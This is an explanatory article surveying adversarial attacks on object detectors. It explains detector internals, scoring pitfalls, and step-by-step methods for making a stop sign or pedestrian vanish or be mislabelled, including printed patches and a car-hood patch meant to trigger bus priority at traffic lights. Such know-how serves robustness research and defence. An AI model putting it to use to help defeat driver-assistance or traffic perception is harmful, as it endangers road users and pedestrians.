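# Adversarial attacks on object detection: hiding a target or making the detector report something else

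## How object detectors work and how they can be made to fail

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and military drones use detectors to find objects in camera footage. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, or to the scene being filmed, that makes the detector return a wrong list.

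Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, tested a disappearance attack on a closed private road. They printed a computed pattern, fixed it to a stop sign and had a vehicle with a camera approach from 20 metres. A passenger would have seen a stop sign with a sticker on it. The detector was a small model from the widely used YOLO family. They counted the attack as successful in a frame if the detector missed the sign, gave it a wrong label or placed its box badly. The pattern had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, because the camera captured too little of it. The attack succeeded in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres and in every frame from 8 to 4 metres. From 4 metres to 1, it succeeded in only 46%, because few such close-ups had been used to compute the pattern.

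### From an image to a list of boxes

A detector first passes the image through many layers of learned filters, which turn the pixels into feature maps. These are coarse grids of numbers in which each cell summarises the edges, textures and shapes around one part of the picture. The model then uses these maps to compute candidate boxes, far more than there are objects. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes YOLOv2, an early YOLO model whose final grid is 32 times coarser than the image, with five candidates per cell. An image 416 pixels square therefore gives 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. Newer models produce more, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,400 for its model's dense output.

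Each YOLOv2 candidate has four numbers for the position and size of its box, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for each class. The candidate's confidence is its objectness score multiplied by its highest class score. The detector first discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold. It then removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the best remaining candidate.

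Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. In an invented street scene, the confidence threshold is 0.5, the IoU limit is 0.4, and every box on a car measures 200 by 100 pixels.

| Candidate | Objectness | Score for "car" | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on a car | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | kept |
| B, same car, 20 pixels to the right of A | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.748 | deleted as a duplicate |
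| C, next car, 160 pixels to the right of A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 | kept |
| D, on a shadow | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | below the threshold |

A and B share 18,000 of the 22,000 square pixels they jointly cover, an IoU of 0.82, so the standard procedure deletes B. A and C share 4,000 of 36,000, an IoU of 0.11, so it keeps both. Although people often call this step merging, it leaves A unchanged rather than averaging it with B.

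If a pattern pushes only A below the threshold, nothing remains to suppress B, and the detector still reports the car with confidence 0.748. To hide the car, the attacker has to push every box that could be reported as the car below the threshold. A falls below it if objectness drops below 0.56 while the class score stays at 0.90, or if the score for "car" drops below 0.53 while objectness stays at 0.95. In the second case, no other class score may rise enough to replace it, or the detector will report the box as a different class. The operator could lower the threshold, but at 0.2 the detector would also report the shadow D. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem in their own data, where attacked objects and ordinary false alarms both tend to have low confidence.

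Thys and colleagues tested two kinds of adversarial patch against YOLOv2 by placing them on images of pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector still found 26.46% of the people when the patch was computed to lower objectness, and 77.58% when it was computed to lower the class score. With a control patch of random noise, it found 87.14%, so part of any patch's effect comes from covering part of the person.

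### Detector families and the steps they expose

YOLO, SSD and RetinaNet are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes densely across the feature maps in a single pass. SSD starts from preset boxes at several scales, and RetinaNet introduced a training loss that stops the many background candidates from outweighing the few real objects. An attacker targets the scores in the dense output, which differ between YOLO versions. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 have a separate objectness value. YOLO26's dense output contains only class scores and four box values per candidate, so an attack written to minimise objectness has to target the class scores instead.

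Two-stage detectors, of which Faster R-CNN is the standard example, first use a region proposal network to mark places that may contain an object. Only the higher-scoring proposals go on to a second stage, which classifies them and refines their boxes. This gives the attacker an additional target. If all proposals on a pedestrian score too low, the classifier never receives them and the pedestrian goes undetected. An attacker who wants a wrong label instead needs the proposals to pass and the classifier to mislabel them. As in most one-stage models, non-maximum suppression (NMS) comes at the end.

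DETR and its successors, including Deformable DETR, DINO and RT-DETR, use a transformer, the type of network also used in large language models, to predict objects as a set. The model has a fixed number of "object queries", and training matches each real object to exactly one of them. This should prevent duplicate detections, so these detectors don't use NMS. The attacker faces a fixed list of predictions instead of a dense set of overlapping boxes. To hide a target, the attacker has to lower the score of the query that detects it without another query detecting it instead.

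The families now overlap. By default, YOLO26 uses an output trained to make one prediction per object, which returns at most 300 detections and needs no NMS. The same trained model also keeps a dense output, with NMS, for users who want slightly higher accuracy. An attacker may therefore face different final steps on two cameras running identical weights.

### What the attacker changes and what the attacker knows

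An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) give the classical form as a clean image x₀ plus a perturbation Δ whose size may not exceed a small budget ε. The attack is targeted if it must produce a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked detectors this way with a budget of 0.031 per pixel, about 8 of the 255 steps of brightness, which people do not notice. Their method adjusts the image while holding the model's weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training.

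An adversarial patch is limited in area rather than in how much it changes each pixel. The attacker can give the pixels inside the patch any values but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The attacked image is x ⊙ (1 − M) + ξ ⊙ M, where x is the original image, ξ is the patch, M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Thys and colleagues used a plainly visible patch, a board of about 40 by 40 centimetres that a person held in front of their body. A patch can also hide objects it doesn't cover. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, showed one that suppressed nearly all of YOLOv3's detections in an image, including those of some objects relatively far from the patch.

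A digital attack edits the image file, while a physical attack places something in the scene, where light, distance, lens and sensor affect how it appears in the image. The literature focuses heavily on digital attacks. Of the fifty classic methods that Yan and Yin tabulate, most of which were developed against image classifiers, only two are marked for physical use. A patch can be used in either kind of attack, and in many papers it is pasted into photographs by computer, which tests much less than printing it does.

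A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute how each pixel affects each score. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but can compute an adversarial pattern on a surrogate model and hope it transfers to the target, or query the target and observe its scores or only its final decisions. Published studies mix these assumptions, so it helps to check what each one allows the attacker. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) allow their attacker a single surrogate detector and low-resolution training images. Wu and colleagues, who were testing a defence, assume their strongest attacker knows the entire defended system except the random numbers it draws while running, but cannot access the digital image stream.

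White-box digital attacks are also used to test the general robustness of detectors. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers 61 detectors and finds at most a weak link between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. The benchmark uses generic attacks to keep results comparable, but according to its limitations section, these may overlook weaknesses specific to detection.

Backdoor attacks are a separate threat in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model errs whenever a chosen trigger appears. They matter here mainly because researchers studying them have closely examined how to score attacks on detectors.

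### The possible errors

Chow and colleagues point out that a detector offers more to attack than an image classifier, because it predicts separately whether an object exists, where it is and what it is. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, leaving it without a box. A mislabelling attack changes the label on an object's box, as when Chow and colleagues made a detector report a stop sign as an umbrella. An appearing attack makes the detector draw a confident box where there is no object.

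Attacks that misplace the box get less attention. *ShrinkBox* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on driver assistance in which the detector still finds the vehicle ahead and labels it correctly, but draws its box too small. Software that estimates distance from an object's apparent size then calculates that the vehicle is further away than it is.

The errors also overlap. Thys and colleagues found that lowering the class score for "person" tended to make the detector report another class instead. One of their patches, optimized to lower both the objectness score and the class score, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector scored "teddy bear" above "person".

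All of these are errors of the detector. In a vehicle, perception feeds a planning module and planning feeds the controls, and each stage relies on the output of the one before it (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026, *SoK*). An error in the list of detected objects can therefore lead to a wrong manoeuvre, but the detector's scores don't show whether it did.

### Scoring an attack

The standard measure of a detector is average precision (AP). An evaluator compares predicted boxes with the true ones and accepts a match if the label is right and the IoU reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Precision is the share of predictions that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some prediction matches. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP.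 mAP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and mAP50–95 averages the results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

Most attack papers report how far mAP falls, which is a poor guide to whether one chosen object vanished. The object can vanish with only a small drop in mAP, or still be detected after a large one. Suppose a test set contains 100 cars and a detector finds them all without a false alarm. An attack that hides one particular car completely, every time, lowers AP from 100 to 99.

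Conversely, mAP can collapse even when the detector still marks every person. If a pedestrian's true box is 60 by 180 pixels and a patch shrinks the predicted box to the upper 80, the IoU is 0.44. That is too low to count as a match, so the result is scored as a false alarm and a missed person, although a car that received this box would presumably still brake. Cao and colleagues show real images in which a patch breaks one person's box into several such fragments. The mAP on these images is close to zero, even though the detector finds at least part of every person.

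An mAP score also doesn't show which type of error the detector made. Chow and colleagues started from a YOLOv3 detector with an mAP of 83.43 on a standard set of photographs. Their vanishing attack reduced it to 0.31, their fabrication attack, which floods the image with false objects, to 1.41, and two versions of a mislabelling attack to 4.58 and 1.73. All four scores are very low, although the vanishing attack leaves the list of boxes nearly empty and the fabrication attack overfills it. The remedies for those two failures would have little in common.

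*BadDet+* (2026) shows that a low mAP can exaggerate an attack's success. It re-scores an earlier backdoor method, meant to make objects disappear, by counting disappearances directly. On the one-stage detector FCOS, the mAP under attack was 4.89, which suggests near-total success, but the attack succeeded in only 28.65% of trials. On Faster R-CNN, the figures were 3.75 and 44.35%. The two measures agreed on the transformer detector DINO, at 0.19 and 97.88%. For ShrinkBox, mAP instead understates the attack. It does not change at all, because the evaluation compares the shrunken boxes with annotations that the attacker has also shrunk.

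An attack success rate avoids some of this if the reader knows what counts as a trial and what counts as a success. *DETOUR* (2026) defines success separately for changing a label, making one class disappear, making everything disappear and inventing an object. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) also measures hiding and altering separately, and counts an alteration only if the original object disappears and the intended false one appears. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which uses radar imagery, still reports mAP but adds the share of targets missed (41.3% under its own attack) and the number of false alarms per image (about one).

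The most common formula for an attack's success rate is one minus the share of true objects that the detector still matches. It has the same problem as IoU, since it counts the pedestrian with the shortened box as a success for the attacker. Cao and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches that person's true box. The choice of test can change which patch ranks higher. When they computed two patches on a small YOLOv3 model and tested them on the same model, their own patch gave the lower mAP (3.21 against 10.83) and the higher conventional success rate (92.09% against 85.28%). The older patch did better on the strict test, succeeding on 80.09% of images against 75.34%.

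Their measure counts an image as a success if at least one person in it goes undetected, so hiding one pedestrian out of five counts as a full success. In a crowd it can also understate success, because the attack on a hidden person counts as a failure if a neighbour's box overlaps that person by a few pixels. For a question about one chosen object, the more useful figure is the share of frames in which that object has no usable box, along with the camera's distances and angles for those frames.

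## Making a chosen object disappear

An attacker who has a copy of a detector can hide an object with much the same procedure used to train it. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the detector's output is from the correct list of boxes. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, writes a list that omits the target, and adjusts the image until the detector's output is close to that list.

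### The calculation, step by step

Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, write one step of the calculation as

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) − α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y′)) ]

- x(t) is the image after t steps. x(0) is the original photograph, with every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.
- θ stands for the detector's weights, which stay fixed.
- y′ is the output the attacker wants: the boxes and labels for the scene, with the target's entry deleted.
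- L is the loss. It is large when the detector's output for x(t) is far from y′ and small when the two nearly agree.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each colour value of each pixel, it gives the direction and rate at which L would change if that value rose slightly.
- sign keeps only the direction of each of those numbers, so a pixel with a small gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.
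- α is the step size, the distance each value moves. The minus sign sends it in the direction that lowers the loss.
- Proj, short for projection, undoes whatever the attacker has no permission to change. In an attack on the whole image, it pulls each value back to within the budget ε of the original. In a patch attack, it restores every pixel outside the patch.

The attacker then runs the detector on the new image, computes a new gradient and repeats. Chow and colleagues used ten steps of 0.008 and limited the total change to each pixel to 0.031. A pixel that always moves the same way reaches this limit on the fourth step, so the later steps mostly correct pixels that started in the wrong direction. The attack took 0.37 seconds to hide every object in one image from YOLOv3.

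Writing y′ requires no human annotation. The attacker can run the detector on the unaltered image, take its predictions as the true list and strike out one entry. The remaining entries matter too, because the loss rises if the other objects in the scene start to disappear. (Changing a label in y′ instead of deleting the entry would give a mislabelling attack.)

A cruder option is to turn the minus sign into a plus and move away from the correct output y. The attacker then has little control over which error results. Chow, Liu and colleagues tried this on four photographs with Faster R-CNN in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020). The detector missed both cats in one photograph and reported false objects in the other three.

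### Why every overlapping candidate has to fall

Chow and colleagues describe the YOLOv3 loss as having separate terms for objectness, box position and class. A candidate responsible for a real object adds −ln(C) to the objectness term, where C is its objectness score, and this is small when C is near 1. Every other candidate adds −ln(1 − C), which is small when C is near 0. The position and class terms count only candidates responsible for an object.

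Deleting a car from y′ reverses the objectness term for the candidate responsible for it and removes that candidate's position and class terms. If y′ is empty, as in Chow and colleagues' hiding attack, the full training loss reduces to −ln(1 − C) summed over all candidates, so the attack targets only objectness.

In the invented street scene from the previous section, candidate A on the car has an objectness of 0.95 and contributes −ln(0.05), or 3.0. Candidate B, a near-duplicate on the same car, has 0.88 and contributes 2.1. A candidate on empty road with an objectness of 0.02 contributes only 0.02. The model computes objectness by squeezing a raw score into the range from 0 to 1, and the slope of −ln(1 − C) with respect to that score is C itself. The optimiser therefore pushes A down with a strength of 0.95, B with 0.88 and the empty road with 0.02, so the attack doesn't need labels showing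 which boxes lie on the car.

The push on B is essential. In the example attack below, the class scores for "car" stay at 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B, and the confidence threshold is 0.5.

| Step | Objectness of A | Confidence of A | Objectness of B | Confidence of B | Box reported on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.88 | 0.748 | A |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.486 | 0.80 | 0.680 | B |
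| 7 | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.61 | 0.519 | B |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.50 | 0.425 | none |

By step 4, A's objectness is below its limit of about 0.56. An attacker who watched only A would stop there, and the detector would report B instead, with a confidence of 0.68. To hide the car, the attacker must also push B's objectness below 0.59, a higher limit than A's because B's class score is lower. The car next to it, under candidate C, can keep its confidence of 0.72 throughout because y′ still includes it.

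The attacker also has to allow for the operator's choice of threshold. Li and Shafto count an object as detected at a confidence of 0.3 or higher, so by their standard the car in the last row, with B at 0.425, is still detected. The loss helps here because minimizing it keeps lowering objectness toward zero instead of stopping at 0.5.

### From region proposals to objectness

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the first attacks on detectors, which already addressed the problem of leftover candidates. They used it on the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. DAG assigns a wrong class to each proposal on an object. At each step, it takes the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly and lowers the sum of their score differences, where each difference is the correct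 class's score minus the wrong class's score. It stops when no such proposals remain or after 150 steps.

Xie and colleagues found that an attack had to fool the detector on more than its original proposals, because changing the image also changes which regions the first stage proposes, and the detector may classify the new ones correctly. They therefore attacked far more proposals than the detector would normally keep. Raising the IoU limit in the first stage's NMS from 0.70 to 0.90 increased the average number of proposals from around 300 to around 3,000 per image. Most plausible boxes then lay within a few pixels of one that DAG had already attacked. On one version of Faster R-CNN, the attack cut mAP from 72.07 to 3.36. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, mAP was 71.97, so the effect depended on the spatial arrangement of the changes and hardly at all on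 their size.

As published, DAG makes the detector mislabel objects, but their boxes may well remain. An attacker could use it to hide a target by choosing "background" as the wrong class for every proposal on that target. Another early method, Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP), attacks the proposal stage. It lowers the objectness of the proposals so that the classifier never receives them, and it pushes the proposed boxes out of place. Neither method works directly on YOLO or SSD, which have no proposal stage.

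Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG), the method of Chow and colleagues, avoids this restriction by using the loss that trained the detector, whatever its parts are. They compared all three methods on a Faster R-CNN model with a clean mAP of 67.37, without choosing which error the detector should make. TOG reduced mAP to 2.64 in 1.7 seconds per image, DAG to 3.56 in 8 seconds and RAP to 4.78 in 4 seconds. TOG was faster partly because it needed ten steps, while the others needed more than thirty. It also altered the images more. Their structural similarity to the originals was 0.86, compared with 0.999 for DAG, where 1 means identical.

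They also defined a hiding attack's success as the share of objects found in the clean image that no box, whatever its label, covers in the attacked one. This excludes DAG's usual result, because a stop sign reported as an umbrella still has a box.

To hide something, the attacker needs to know how the detector expresses that a location is empty. Li and Shafto adapted TOG to five detectors and chose these losses for hiding:

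| Detector | Loss under attack |
|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | objectness |
| SSD and RetinaNet | class loss, which includes a "background" class |
| Faster R-CNN | objectness of the proposals, and class loss of the second stage |
| Cascade R-CNN | objectness of the first proposals, and class losses of all later stages |

SSD and RetinaNet have no separate objectness score, so the attack has to make them score "background" higher than "car". Faster R-CNN can be attacked at two stages, because the attack can either prevent the object from being proposed or make the classifier reject the proposal as background. Cascade R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN with further rounds of refinement, each with its own class loss. Li and Shafto expected these additional losses to make a detector harder to attack. A change to a pixel that lowers one loss may raise another, and the more losses the attack combines, the less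 likely a single change is to lower them all.

YOLO26's dense output has no objectness score or background class, so a location counts as empty only if all its class scores are low.

### One pattern for many images

A perturbation computed for one image is closely fitted to that image, its size and the model attacked. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations for images 416 pixels square, which reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 0.56. When they resized the attacked images to 352 pixels and ran the same model on them, mAP recovered to 25.26. Resizing weakened the DAG attack more. Its images, made at 600 pixels for Faster R-CNN, gave an mAP of 62.89 at 300 pixels, close to the clean score of 65.33 at that size. An attacker therefore needs to know how the system prepares its images as well as which model it uses.

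Computing a new perturbation for every frame is also too slow for a live camera. It takes 0.37 seconds per frame, while YOLOv3 needed about 0.03 seconds for a detection in these experiments. The attacker can instead compute one perturbation in advance that works on any image. To do this, the attacker draws images from a large collection, computes the gradient on each with the current perturbation added, and adjusts the perturbation a little each time. The final perturbation lowers the loss on most of the images.

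Chow and colleagues built such a universal perturbation by going through 12,800 training images up to 50 times. This took 8 hours for one YOLOv3 model, but adding the finished perturbation to a new image took about a thousandth of a second. The universal perturbation was weaker than one tailored to a single image. It lowered the YOLOv3 model's mAP from 72.51 to 20.44, while the tailored hiding attack lowered it to 0.58. On the larger of two SSD models, the universal perturbation lowered mAP from 79.83 to 46.17, and the tailored attack lowered it to 9.90.

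They call this a black-box attack because adding the finished perturbation requires no further access to the model. They use the term loosely, since they computed each perturbation on the same detector they then attacked. Their attacker also has to alter the image file between the camera and the detector.

A universal patch removes the second requirement. The optimiser works the same way, but it can change only the pixels of a small region, which it pastes into each training image at a different place and scale. The patch has to work on people, vehicles or signs that did not appear in those images.

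### The person patch of 2019

Thys and colleagues applied this to pedestrians. Making one pattern that works on all of them is harder than for stop signs, which all look alike, because people differ in clothing, build and posture, and there is no fixed spot for the patch.

They first ran YOLOv2 on the Inria dataset, a collection of photographs of full-length pedestrians, to get a box around each person. The patch started as random pixels. In each round, they placed the current version at the centre of every box, after rotating it by up to 20 degrees and randomly varying its size, brightness, contrast and noise. They then ran the detector on a batch of these images and adjusted the patch to lower

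L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score anywhere in the image. The other two terms, with α and β as their weights, favour colours that a printer can reproduce and smooth transitions between them. (This α has nothing to do with the step size above.)

Another way to deal with leftover candidates is to minimise only the highest score. In the street scene, the optimiser would lower A's objectness until it fell below B's, then start lowering B's. Because it always works on the strongest candidate, no box can keep a high score while the others fall.

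They also computed a patch that lowers the product of the objectness and class scores, rather than only one of them. The table compares recall at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58% |
| Lowers objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

The order of the last two rows is a little surprising, because YOLOv2 compares the product of objectness and class score with its threshold. Thys and colleagues don't explain it, but using the product may let the optimiser make progress by lowering the class score, which was much less effective on its own.

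The first row is 100% by construction, because the test counted only people YOLOv2 had found in the unaltered images. The patches were digital, pasted into the test photographs in the same way as during training. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch and filmed people holding it. They judged that it worked "quite well" but gave no count. The patch's position mattered both in the photographs and on film. When the pasted patch failed, it was usually off-centre, as one would expect, since it had always been at the centre of the box during training. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

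Seven years later, person patches still build on this design. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that the rest of the detector can compensate for an attack on a single score. Their patch, TriPatch, lowers the average confidence of all person candidates above a threshold, not just the strongest. A second loss term moves confident boxes away from the real person, and a third aims to disrupt NMS. They report higher success rates than earlier patches against several detectors that the attacker cannot inspect.

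The reasoning behind the third term is questionable. For each pair among the most confident boxes, the term multiplies both confidences by a quantity that grows with the boxes' overlap. Yan and colleagues say this makes the boxes more likely to suppress each other. But the optimiser lowers the term, which it can do by moving the boxes apart. With candidates A and B at their original confidences and an IoU limit of 0.4, reducing their overlap from 0.82 to 0.3 would lower the term from 0.59 to 0.41, and NMS would then keep both. Even if every pair overlapped heavily, NMS would still keep the strongest box. The term can help to hide someone only by lowering the confidences, which the first term already does.

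### Detectors without duplicates to suppress

Recent work still commonly assumes white-box access. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against patches and tests it against an attacker who knows the detector's architecture and weights. It was less clear whether knowing the model would help as much against newer detection transformers, such as DETR and DINO. These lack the dense objectness scores that many older attacks target, and they rely on attention, in which each location in the feature map gathers a weighted mix of information from other locations.

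Attention offered little protection. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) compared the attention maps in DETR before and after several attacks. On a clean image, the map highlighted the whole shape of the object. Two standard gradient attacks shrank the highlighted area, and the paper's own attack shrank it even more. A 2025 attack called AFOG, which works on the detection loss and learns where in the image to concentrate its changes, also caused the attention to collapse as a side effect.

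*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) makes that side effect the goal. The attack runs the detector on the clean image, finds the locations inside the detected boxes, and sets a false attention pattern as the target for them. The simplest such pattern gives every part of the image equal weight, so each location on a car receives the same average of the whole scene instead of information about its surroundings. The update follows the formula above, but L measures the distance to the false attention pattern and does not use the detector's list of boxes.

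The test used 5,000 images from the COCO dataset. The attack ran for ten iterations and could change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 of 255 steps. The table gives mAP50–95 for four of the eight models tested. The names after "DINO" refer to the network that extracts its features.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG (2025) | Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
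| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 1.44 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 11.56 |

Random noise with the same budget left DETR-R50 at 39.9 mAP. The EVA model, which has over a billion parameters, held up best but still lost 81% of its mAP. The choice of false pattern made little difference on DETR-R50, where all four patterns tested brought mAP below 3. On DINO with Swin-L, mAP ranged from 1.44 to 9.22 depending on the pattern, and the equal-weight pattern gave 4.73.

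This attack is probably strong partly because it also stops a second query from detecting the object after the attacker has suppressed the first, which is the transformer's version of the leftover-box problem. All the queries read the same output from the attention layers, so once that output is corrupt, the second query has no better information than the first. The last of DETR's six attention layers, which feeds the queries directly, was the most effective to attack.

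These figures measure failure across whole images. Jayasundara and colleagues attack every detected object at once and report mAP, but they do not count the objects that vanished. The obvious way to hide a single car without affecting the rest of the street would be to restrict the false pattern to that car's locations, but their experiments do not include this. Because attention lets each location draw on the others, the detections of neighbouring cars might also change.

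## Making the detector report a different object

An attacker hides an object by striking its entry from y′, the list of boxes the detector is supposed to return. The attacker can also edit that list in other ways. The resulting errors are easy to confuse, because they all tend to lower mAP. For a photograph of a car and a pedestrian, the lists would be:

| Attack | y′ for this photograph |
|---|---|
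| Hiding the car | pedestrian |
| Mislabelling the car | "bus" in the car's box; pedestrian |
| Drawing detections to a patch | "tv" in a box around the patch; nothing else |
| Distorting the car's box | "car" in a shifted or shrunken box; pedestrian |

The iterative calculation stays the same. Chow and colleagues regard the unchanged boxes in a mislabelling attack as camouflage, because anyone who checks only the number and location of detected objects sees nothing wrong.

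### Why a new label is harder to get than no label

To hide a car, the attacker only has to push its confidence below the threshold, but making the detector report the car as a bus requires keeping objectness high while raising the "bus" score above both the threshold and the "car" score.

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) show in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* that objectness multiplies the scores for "car" and "bus" alike, so it doesn't affect which label scores higher. It does help determine whether the higher score passes the threshold.

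The outcome also depends on how the detector computes class scores. YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN use a softmax, which makes all class scores add up to 1, so one score can rise only if others fall. YOLOv3 and most later YOLO models use a sigmoid, which converts each class's raw score separately. Suppose a candidate on a car has an objectness of 0.95 and class scores of 0.85 for "car" and 0.10 for "bus", and the confidence threshold is 0.5. The table shows what happens when an attack moves the raw scores by 4 units.

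| Change to the raw scores | Softmax, car / bus | Reported | Sigmoid, car / bus | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 / 0.10 | car | 0.85 / 0.10 | car |
| "Car" down by 4 | 0.09 / 0.60 | bus | 0.09 / 0.10 | nothing |
| "Bus" up by 4 | 0.13 / 0.86 | bus | 0.85 / 0.86 | car and bus |
| Both changes | 0.00 / 0.99 | bus | 0.09 / 0.86 | bus |

If the detector uses a softmax, an attacker who only lowers the "car" score still makes it report "bus", because the lost probability has to go to the other classes. A sigmoid scores each class separately, so the same attack hides the car, and raising only the "bus" score leaves both labels above the threshold. If the software allows only one label per box, "bus" may win by just 0.01, and a slight change in the light could switch the label back to "car".

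A mislabelling attack can still fail when the detector uses a softmax. If "bus" rises by only 2.1 units, the two classes score 0.50 and 0.48. Multiplying by the objectness gives confidences of 0.47 and 0.45, which are too low for the detector to report either class. In Faster R-CNN, the lost probability can also go to the "background" class. A mislabelling attack that is too weak may therefore hide the object instead. Hiding attacks have more margin for error, because they still succeed if they lower the scores further than necessary.

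Leftover candidates are a problem for this attack too, because non-maximum suppression usually compares only boxes with the same label. If the attack relabels one candidate on the car as a bus but leaves its near-duplicate labelled as a car, the detector reports both.

### Stop signs reported as people

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) used white-box access to Faster R-CNN to compute printable stop signs that the model was meant to report as a person or a sports ball. Faster R-CNN classifies many overlapping proposals on one sign, so they minimised the average classification loss over all of them, using the same target class, such as "person", for each.

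The step that discards surplus proposals has no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran the first stage, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, updated the pattern and repeated the process. A second loss term penalised the pattern for making the sign look different from a real stop sign. They also changed only the red area, so that people could still read the white lettering.

They photographed each printed sign indoors from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle. The detector gave the "person" sign its intended label in 13 photographs (87%). It gave the "sports ball" sign its intended label in only 6 (40%) and reported a cake in 8 others. Each sign kept the detector from reporting a stop sign as its top result in 14 of the 15 photographs, so making it report a chosen label can be much harder than suppressing the correct one. Fainter versions of the patterns did much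 worse, and the "person" version succeeded in only 2 photographs.

Chen and colleagues counted detections with a confidence of at least 0.3, below the software's default of 0.5, and describe this as a stricter test for the attacker. The lower threshold does make hiding an object harder, but it makes mislabelling easier because a weak "person" detection also counts as a success. Four of the 13 successes had confidences between 0.41 and 0.49. At the default threshold, the detector would have reported nothing in those photographs, and the success rate would have been 60%.

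They then filmed the signs from a car approaching at 5 to 15 mph in a parking lot, starting about 200 feet away. A real stop sign stood next to each printed one, and the detector found the real sign in every frame.

| Printed sign | Frames | Wrong label | "Stop sign" | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at "person" | 405 | 190 (person) | 1 | 214 |
| Aimed at "sports ball" | 445 | 161 (sports ball) | 0 | 284 |
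| Aimed at any error | 367 | 6 (bird) | 0 | 361 |

In the road tests, the mislabelling attacks mostly hid the stop sign instead of changing its label. The detector failed to report a stop sign in nearly every frame, but it reported the attacker's chosen label in fewer than half. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the "sports ball" label is partly reasonable, because the pattern looks as if someone had painted a ball on the sign and the detector drew its box around that part.

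### Cars reported as buses

A more flexible attack uses one patch that relabels any car. Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, designed such a patch for the hood of a car passing a traffic camera. They had in mind a traffic-light system that gives buses priority. They assume the attacker has a few minutes of video from that camera or a similar one and knows that the detector is one of several common models.

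During training, they pasted the patch onto many cars in each frame. Thys and colleagues had always placed their patch at the centre of a person's box, but a car's hood is often elsewhere. When a car is close to the camera and near the edge of the frame, the camera also sees its side, which moves the hood away from the centre of the box. Shapira and colleagues therefore shifted the centre of the patch to (u, v):

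u = p + a · (q · max(p, 1 − p))² · (p − 0.5)

v = q + b · q² · (q − 0.5)

Here p and q give the centre of the car's box as fractions of the frame's width and height, measured from the top left. The constants a and b depend on the camera, and were 0.2 and 1 for their main video. The patch does not shift for a car at the centre of the frame. For a car centred at p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the formula gives u = 0.923 and v = 0.636, which moves the patch 45 pixels right and 39 pixels down in a 1920 by 1080 frame.

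Next, to find the candidates to attack, Shapira and colleagues recorded each car's box in the clean frame. Then, before non-maximum suppression, they collected every candidate in the attacked frame that sufficiently overlapped that box, whatever its label. Selecting only candidates labelled "car" would miss some of them, because the detector stops giving them that label as the patch improves.

The loss has one term that lowers the "car" score for candidates still labelled as cars, another that raises the "bus" score for all the collected candidates, and a third that keeps colour transitions smooth. The "bus" term has four times the weight of the "car" term. If the "car" score fell too quickly, a candidate could drop below the threshold before the "bus" score had risen, as in the sigmoid example above.

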